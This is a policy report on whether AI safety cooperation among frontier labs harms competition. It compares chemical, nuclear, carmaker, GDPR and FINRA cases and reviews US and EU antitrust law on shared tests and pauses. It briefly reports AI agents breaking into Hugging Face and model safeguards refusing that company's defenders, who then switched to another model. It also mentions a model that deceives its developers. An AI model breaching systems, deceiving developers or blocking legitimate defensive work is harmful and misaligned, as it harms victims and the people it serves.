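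Security companies outside the project could not scan their customers' systems with Mythos Preview, and software firms outside it could not check their own code with the model or build products on it. These companies also missed the information that members exchanged. Any direct competitor in the project had months to find and fix flaws, and to learn to work with a much stronger model, before they could start. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release between February and June, so the head start was temporary, but AI products change a great deal in four months.

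Anthropic had a serious reason for the limit, since a model that finds an unknown flaw for a system's owner can also find it for an attacker. A public release would reach both on the same day, while restricted access gives defenders time to repair the software first. People without access can also benefit. Foxxe Labs reports that the project found 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may be using. OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

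Drawing partly on an analysis in ProMarket, aicentral objects that AI firms have overstated security risks before to justify restricting their models. Both accounts may be partly right, because a restriction can protect the public and also help the lab's chosen partners. The security motive would be easier to trust if a lab published its conditions for access, applied them to competitors as well as partners, and set a date or a test for ending the restriction.

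Safeguards on public models can also block defenders. The Stack reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face's security staff, who turned to a Chinese model instead. The models could not distinguish people studying an attack from people preparing one. Hugging Face advised other companies on how to avoid such a "guardrail lockout" and keep an attacker's data and stolen credentials inside their own systems. Running a model on a company's own machines makes this possible.

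In this case, the American labs' refusal to serve certain customers sent business to the kind of developer that critics say restrictions hold back. An open-weight developer with looser safeguards can serve any customer the incumbents turn away, which helps competition but weakens any protection the restriction gave. The developer would lose this advantage if a common rule required the same safeguards of everyone.

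### What smaller developers say

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, is among the most direct critics. In a blog post that Mills quotes, he replied to Amodei's September essay that the appeals to safety seemed to be cover for limiting competition, with the biggest labs writing the rules that every other developer would have to follow. Gomez has an interest here too, since Cohere's safety policy had none of the five elements METR looked for in 2025.

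Yet in November Cohere also signed the Paris declaration, which calls for common technical standards, as did Mistral, the French developer known for its open-weight models. Cohere's two positions are compatible if it objects to who writes the standards, because presidents and prime ministers convened the Paris meeting, while three incumbents are planning the Standards Authority. But signing a broad declaration requires little of a company, and neither Cohere nor Mistral has yet had to say how much testing it would accept or who should pay for it.

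Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Mills cites a Concordia AI study that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluation results with a release between July 2025 and June 2026. The other five may have found testing too expensive, tested without publishing the results, or faced no requirement to do either. Z.ai gave outside testers deep access, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difference.

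Small developers would also face a chip shortage under any safety regime. Mills argues that the price and supply of chips already shut out most start-ups before compliance becomes a factor. He also reports that some market commentators fear an agreement on pacing would hurt challengers most, because they depend on improving quickly while established firms can rely on long-term chip contracts. A limit only at the frontier, like the one OpenAI proposed, would avoid much of this harm.

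### Prices, open-weight models and the lead

Customers are paying far less than before for the same capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT's FutureTech group, puts the fall at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If cooperation had already weakened competition badly, prices might have risen instead.

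A customer's bill depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. An index that Oxford researchers published in August 2026 tracks the price of a task. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If the price per token falls by 90% but a model uses eight times as many tokens, the task costs only 20% less. *The Price of Progress* also reports that running one popular software benchmark now costs thousands of dollars with some models. Prices have fallen sharply for customers who are content with last year's capability, but those who always want the best model may be spending more.

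The collapse in prices is weak evidence on whether the market is competitive. Prices can fall because chips improve, researchers find more efficient methods, or competitors force each other to accept lower margins. The MIT group tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so no single seller controls the price. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall in prices each year to better methods. A monopolist would also have gained from better methods and might have passed some of the savings on to customers.

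Open-weight models limit what the leading labs can charge for older capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A customer who objects to an incumbent's price can therefore wait a few months and run a comparable model elsewhere. The short lag is also some evidence that shared safety work had not prevented developers from competing just behind the frontier by then. But open-weight developers can learn from incumbents' published research and model outputs, so a short lag doesn't prove that they could lead.

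By one count, the market lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. So many changes would be unlikely if a cartel had settled who would lead and when. But the count doesn't measure entry, since three companies could pass the lead among themselves 17 times without a newcomer holding it. It also covers only models that the public can use, so a lab that keeps its strongest model for selected partners may be months ahead of the top-ranked model.

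Most of the price data also come from before any shared arrangement could have had much effect, which is a problem for both sides. The Forum's exchange of information began in March 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the standards body was still only a plan in late 2026. Over the same period, chip supply, export controls, investment and the models themselves all changed, and any of these changes could hide an effect of cooperation or be mistaken for one.

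Researchers could learn more by comparing uses of AI that the restrictions affect with uses they don't. Safeguards and limited releases mainly affect cyber security and some biology, and hardly affect translation or bookkeeping. If, after 2026, the price of a given level of skill fell more slowly in security work than in translation, and open-weight developers gained customers mainly in security, the restrictions would be a likely cause. But costlier safeguards could produce the same pattern without any loss of competition, so researchers would also need the labs' profit margins in each field, which the labs don't publish.

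## Evidence from other industries that set safety rules jointly

AI labs have not cooperated on safety long enough for the slower effects to show. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, carmakers and stockbrokers have decades of experience with joint rules, and in some cases researchers could compare firms that followed a rule with firms that didn't.

### The chemical industry's code of practice

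In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could have complied by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in roughly the first decade.

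King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Their data were the toxic-release reports that US factories must file with the government, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

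Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, the annual rate of decline in total releases increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also have worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer tell a careful company from a careless one by how it responded to criticism.

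The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make their improvement look smaller. The whole industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

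Companies chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods predicts a plant's membership from the circumstances of its owner's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. But that pressure doesn't directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits.

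Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The size of this effect is uncertain. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat different sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution in several versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another.

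### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that the programme reduced these accidents at members' plants by 69%, with 1.32 a year per 100 plants compared with 4.31 without the programme. Members' plants still had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12.

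That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a result this strong would occur by chance up to one time in ten if the programme had no effect. The economists found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but it is hard to say how many.

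Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what a company gains from each kind of improvement. Preventing accidents lowers insurance costs and reduces claims, and managers can do much of it cheaply by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law didn't regulate several of the chemicals, so a company could spend heavily and get little back.

Similarly, an AI lab benefits directly if it prevents the theft of its model or stops an agent from deleting a customer's files, but it benefits less from preventing a user from harming strangers. If labs behave as chemical companies did, a voluntary standard will do more to protect labs and their customers than to protect strangers. Yet protecting strangers is where fear of rivals is most likely to lead labs to cut corners.

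### What outside certification added

The chemical association eventually tightened its checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that campaigners telephoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other chemical companies, but these weren't audits and didn't identify breaches of the law. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent body and renew it every three years.

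The change let researchers compare members with non-members before and after certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The published version of the accident study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and finds no significant effect either, though serious accidents are rare, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Li and colleagues found in their draft that the programme itself no longer made a significant difference to accidents between 1995 and 2010, possibly because the rest of the industry had caught up.

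These results give reason for caution about plans that rely on outside auditors. The chemical industry's certifiers examined management practices, but a company can have a well-documented system for reducing pollution without reducing it much. The auditors whom labs must hire under the White House Accord will also assess a company's controls. An evaluator who measures what a model can do, or how often its safeguards fail, is more like someone who measures emissions at the factory fence.

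### Nuclear operators and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators lost the public's trust in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, many utility managers saw nuclear plants as assets like any other, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for themselves and inspect each other's plants.

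The fullest account of the institute is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who drew on well over 100 interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change. Interviews can reveal how pressure works inside an industry, but they can't establish how many accidents that pressure prevented.

INPO differs from Responsible Care mainly in what happens to a company that performs badly. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of an operator to the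 NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Nuclear operators also pay for each other's accidents. According to figures in the trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor that are now out of date, an operator covered the first $300 million of damage to others, and the whole industry shared liability of more than $10 billion beyond that. With about 100 reactors in the country, one disaster could cost roughly $100 million per reactor, even at plants with perfect records. The operators also feared that another accident would lead politicians to close all their plants. Each therefore had a financial reason to care whether the others were cutting corners.

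It was also easier for the utilities to help each other than it is for AI labs, which compete for the same customers everywhere. In the institute's early years most utilities were regulated monopolies in their own areas, so an operator that shared a safety improvement didn't lose customers to the company that received it.

The safety record of US nuclear plants improved. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) report in *Learning by Accident?* that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. These outages matter for safety because most begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on its equipment. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often.

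It is much less clear how much of this INPO caused. David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the safety effort of those years. From the late 1990s, new electricity markets also gave many owners a stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention as common in concentrated industries. The same problem would arise if all the leading AI labs joined a standards body at once.

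The institute didn't prevent every serious lapse. In the 27 years after Three Mile Island, 38 American reactors had to close for at least a year while their owners restored safety margins. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

Andrew King later identified what successful programmes have in common, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* They discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. After the 2010 disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Safety is not proprietary* reached a similar view of offshore drilling, and called for stronger government oversight and a new safety culture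 within the industry. Nobody has yet tested which element matters most, but an AI body with standards and no credible penalty would resemble the early Responsible Care more than INPO.

### Carmakers that stopped competing on cleaner exhaust

Critics of joint safety work also fear that incumbents will use it to slow improvement. The two clearest precedents come from carmakers, and both began with legitimate technical talks.

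In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The large American carmakers decided to work on the problem together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. One benefit was that a single company's invention could reach every car on the road.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices on the same date. One device returned fumes from the engine's crankcase to be burned. According to the complaint, the companies agreed to wait until the 1963 models to fit it nationwide, although they could have done so a year earlier.

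The agreement was harmful because it combined shared patents with a common date for introducing cleaner cars. A carmaker that had to give its rivals any invention for free could still have gained by selling the cleaner car first. Agreeing on the date removed that advantage and much of the companies' reason to invent.

Independent manufacturers helped to end one delay in fitting exhaust controls to cars. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit them before the 1967 models. State law made the controls compulsory once the state had approved two suitable devices, and in June 1964 it approved four of the independent manufacturers' devices. The carmakers then said they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

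Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County official, had been writing to the carmakers about smog since 1953. In 1965 the county asked the Justice Department to investigate, and a federal grand jury heard evidence before the government filed a civil case. The companies settled within the year without admitting guilt, so no court tested the allegations. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because a driver gains almost nothing from paying for a cleaner exhaust if everyone else's car stays dirty.

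The second case concerns diesel cars in Europe. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which a car can remove by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about the system. In July 2021 the European Commission decided that the companies had also used these meetings to operate a cartel between 2009 and 2014.

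The companies had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills, and average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others did not intend to clean exhaust much better than the law required, and could do the same without worrying that a rival would advertise a cleaner car. They treated the legal limit as a target, although the technology could have cleaned the exhaust further.

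The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The magazine Der Spiegel made the arrangement public in July 2017, and Commission officials searched company premises that October. The decision includes no estimate of how much extra pollution the agreement caused. The Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

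It also told the companies that they could standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of AdBlue, and develop a shared software platform for dosing it. None of these required a company to reveal how clean its next car would be. AI labs could similarly share a test without telling each other how far they plan to exceed the release threshold.

In both cases, customers had little reason to notice weaker safety because they bore little of the harm. The meetings were also technical enough to look harmless to outsiders. The European cartel was exposed only when a participant with a strong incentive to confess came forward, more than a year after the meetings covered by the decision had ended. A body of AI labs would be easier to monitor if it published its minutes and admitted outside engineers, whatever antitrust law requires.

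### Europe's data-protection law and small suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle personal data since 25 May 2018, shows what can happen to small firms when a costly rule covers almost everyone. Legislators wrote it, so it isn't evidence about rules that rivals agree among themselves.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, measuring visits and similar services. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17%, about as much as if a market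 of ten equal firms had shrunk to eight or nine.

The rise came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. The law is a likely cause given this pattern and the timing, since little else would have made thousands of websites drop vendors in the same week. But the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. It lasted only in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely. The study also measures how many websites use a vendor, not how much they pay it, and a vendor that lost websites did not necessarily close.

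Website owners may have preferred large vendors because they could be held responsible for a vendor's mistakes and trusted well-known companies to comply. A bank might choose a large AI developer for the same reasons, so a small developer could lose customers even if it met every safety requirement.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger and longer-lasting changes among phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Most of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in entry is probably the more serious loss. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Using a model of user demand, the economists estimated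 that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

That last figure depends heavily on the model, and even the counts are harder to interpret than those for websites. The law affected apps sold around the world, so there was no clearly unaffected group for comparison. Google also tightened its store's technical requirements in 2018, which would have removed some abandoned apps anyway. Neither study measures what people gained in privacy.

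The app result applies mainly to AI products that cost little to develop. A student can write an app in a few weeks, and a day with a lawyer may cost more than the app will ever earn. Published cost estimates suggest that testing adds little to what a developer spends on training a model near the frontier. Firms that adapt someone else's model are more like the app makers, and a rule that covered them could lead many to give up.

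### Small brokers under FINRA

FINRA, the model for the AI body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, began work in 2007, when two older self-regulators merged. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and can expel them. By its own counts, it had about 5,000 member firms at the end of 2007 and about 3,300 at the end of 2023, a fall of a third. Most members are small, so most of the firms that disappeared were probably small.

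The number of people registered to sell investments fell much less, from about 670,000 to 630,000. The average firm therefore grew from about 134 registered people to about 190. High fixed compliance costs would produce this pattern, because merging lets firms spread the cost of compliance staff over more brokers.

Other causes would also have reduced the number of brokerage firms, which was already falling before 2007. The financial crisis of 2008 closed some, and cheap online trading drove commissions towards zero, which hurt small brokers who relied on them. Many brokers also became investment advisers, who charge clients a fee and are regulated by the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state instead of FINRA. Some may have switched to escape FINRA's rules, but clients' preference for fees over commissions would also have encouraged the change.

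A better test of FINRA's effect would compare brokers on either side of a size cut-off in its rules, or before and after a single costly rule, because total membership also reflects other causes. Brokers' conduct can't show how well FINRA protects customers either, because almost every broker that deals with the public must belong, leaving few non-members to compare them with. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015 that about 7% of financial advisers had a history of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found work at another firm, but the 7% figure might have been higher without FINRA.

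FINRA also has safeguards that the planned AI body may lack. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members and reserves three seats for small firms. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI will depend on its design.

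Demis Hassabis's July plan addressed some of these choices. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he wanted most of the board to be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. But Hassabis expected labs to volunteer for testing because it would be prestigious, so customers might still want exempt start-ups to be tested.

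### What AI labs have in common with each case

| Case | Binding? | Who set the rule | Effect on safety | Effect on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | On association members, with almost no penalties | Chemical companies | No fall in pollution beyond that of non-members; probably fewer accidents at first | No estimate |
| INPO | In practice, through insurance and the NRC | Nuclear operators, under a government regulator | Large improvement, with INPO's share unclear | No estimate |
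| US carmakers, 1969 case | By private agreement, as alleged | Carmakers | Later pollution controls, as alleged | No estimate |
| German carmakers, 2021 decision | By private agreement | Carmakers | Weaker competition to exceed the legal limit | No estimate |
| GDPR | By law | EU legislators | These studies did not measure privacy gains | Half as many new apps; a mostly temporary shift to large web vendors |
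| FINRA | Yes, for almost all brokers | An industry body under the SEC | Unclear, with no comparable brokers outside | A third fewer firms, for several reasons |

No single industry shows how much a given gain in safety reduces competition, because the four cases of industry cooperation contain almost no evidence about entry, and the two cases about entry contain little about safety.

Like chemical companies, AI labs write their own targets and share a reputation that one careless member can damage. But there are far fewer AI labs, so it is harder for a careless one to go unnoticed. They resemble nuclear operators in being few and in fearing that one disaster would bring harsh regulation for everyone, but they lack the operators' shared liability, a regulator that can close any of them, and a monopoly that would let them help each other without losing business. One expert surveyed by Saeri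 and colleagues suggested a mutual insurance scheme, which would create shared liability.

Labs most resemble the carmakers when they discuss a threshold that all of them must meet, because much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. One helpful difference is that labs release new models every few months and compete hard on capability, so a secret delay would be harder to keep up than in an industry that changed its products once a year. But a secret agreement to do no more testing than the threshold requires would be easier to keep, since customers rarely see the tests.

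Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a separate law made every factory, member or not, report its toxic releases. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent register. The repository promised in Paris could become one if every developer had to report to it.

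## Antitrust law and the line between safety cooperation and restraint of trade

European regulators punished the German carmakers under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The same body of law applies when AI labs cooperate. It may also deter some useful cooperation, because a cautious lawyer can advise against an arrangement that a court would have allowed.

### What Section 1 prohibits

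Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab that delays a model on its own doesn't break it, even if rivals then independently delay theirs. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down. In a 1939 case, a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and demanding minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had spoken to each other.

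Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including those that fix prices or divide up customers. In these cases, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", usually in three steps. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants show that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

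Suppose three labs adopt a common test for hacking ability and tell each other their results and launch dates. Customers who sued under the rule of reason would first have to show that AI models had become more expensive or improved more slowly as a result. The labs could answer that the test helps buyers compare models. The customers might reply that the test would have helped buyers just as much if the labs had kept their launch dates to themselves.

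Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement of that rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some restrictions, and the NCAA still lost. AI labs would find it harder to claim the same treatment, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

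Companies worry about even unlikely lawsuits because the penalties are so large. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 5% less for three months. The subscribers have lost $60 million, which the law triples to $180 million. They can collect all of it from a single defendant, which has no right to make the other defendants pay their share.

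### When safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The association argued that price competition would encourage cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

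The main argument for common safety rules, that rivalry leads labs to cut corners, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. A lab would have a better defence if it could show that the agreement improved competition. For example, a hospital might use a shared test to find out which models leak patient data. This could partly solve the problem Leland described, in which good products disappear because buyers can't recognise them. The engineers' ban, by contrast, weakened competition by keeping clients from comparing prices.

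Preventing a stranger from building a weapon fits this defence less well, because the benefit goes to people outside the market. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to rely on that through years of litigation.

Courts have also dealt with companies that used safety standards against competitors. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the code, and he helped draft an inquiry about the kind of device a new rival, Hydrolevel, was selling. The subcommittee's chairman replied with a letter that made such devices look unsafe, and the leading firm used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's. In 1982 the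 Supreme Court held the society liable, whether or not it had approved of the letter or gained from it. A standards body run by AI labs would face a similar danger if an incumbent's employee decided how a vague threshold applied to a newcomer's model.

### Partial shelter for joint research, and the position in Europe

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint projects under the rule of reason. If a project's members notify the government within 90 days of signing, they owe only actual damages, which would reduce the $180 million in the example to $60 million. They may also recover their legal costs from someone who brings a frivolous case.

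In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify for the Act's protection, because it covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could protect a joint evaluation without protecting a promise to withhold models that fail it.

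In 2004, Congress extended the Act to standards bodies that are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably have to give other developers and users a real say. Even then, the three founders could face triple damages for their own conduct.

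FINRA, the model for that body, is in a stronger legal position because a government agency supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stockbrokers' fixed commissions, which would have been illegal price-fixing in most industries, were immune from antitrust claims because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over them. No agency yet has comparable authority over AI standards.

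The European Union reaches similar results by a different route. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on technical development. Companies can claim an exemption if their agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
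3. The restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The agreement doesn't eliminate competition.

A joint evaluation could meet these conditions more easily than a pause, especially if each lab contributed tests the others lacked. All the leading American labs sell in Europe, and an American exemption wouldn't protect them from European enforcement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

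### From sharing tests to agreeing on a pause

No court has decided how these rules apply to safety cooperation among AI labs. The table gives the most likely answers under general US doctrine.

| Practice | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Rule of reason, low risk | Keeping the tests from newcomers that need them |
| Sharing threat data | Rule of reason, low risk, with an exemption for some cyber threats | Adding prices, launch dates or plans for new capabilities |
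| A common release threshold | Uncertain | A binding promise to hold models back, or not to exceed the minimum |
| A coordinated pause | Possibly illegal per se | Fixed dates and penalties for leaving |

Labs that share tests still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. The main danger is exclusion. For instance, customers might demand a certificate, and the incumbents might refuse to let a smaller developer take the test.

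Companies have more explicit protection when they share threat data. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts pointed to an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Congress gave that law an expiration date, so the exemption continues only if Congress renews it.

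Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers safety research shared between frontier labs, but he would prefer Congress to say so. A warning about stolen passwords clearly concerns the kind of threat lawmakers had in mind, but a finding that a model deceives its developers is harder to fit into a cybersecurity law, even though another lab might need it just as urgently.

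A common release threshold could be lawful cooperation or an illegal restraint of trade, depending on what the labs agree to do. Labs take little legal risk if they agree how to measure a dangerous capability and then decide separately how to respond to the result. They take more if they promise each other not to sell a model that scores above a certain level, because that promise limits output. An agreement to do no more than the threshold requires would be the hardest to defend, since it would suppress competition on safety, as the European Commission found the carmakers had done.

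Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the best-developed proposal for a coordinated pause. In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop developing similar models. The labs then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once their models meet agreed safety standards.

According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. But such a pause might achieve little, because a lab that stops alone mostly changes who is ahead. If the labs formally promise each other to stop, a court might hold the promise per se illegal as a limit on output.

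In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend but not legally safe, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

Two recent cases about hotel prices show how courts might disagree over such an auditor. In both, customers claimed that casino hotels had fixed prices by using the same software to recommend room rates. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels mostly followed the software's recommendations and knew their rivals were also supplying private data. A year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. AI labs might face a similar accusation if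 they gave one auditor their private test results and stopped work whenever it told them to. The comparison is imperfect, because prices affect competition much more directly than safety results do.

The features that would make a pause work also increase its legal risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's race models, firms are more willing to hold back when each can see what the other is doing and respond to a breach. Such monitoring and penalties would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A law that ordered every lab to stop at a given threshold would remove most of this risk, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

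### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in a federal court in northern California. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, the day Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

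The plaintiffs allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis confirmed the agreement on the day Amodei's essay appeared. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and the plaintiffs say the companies did everything in public.

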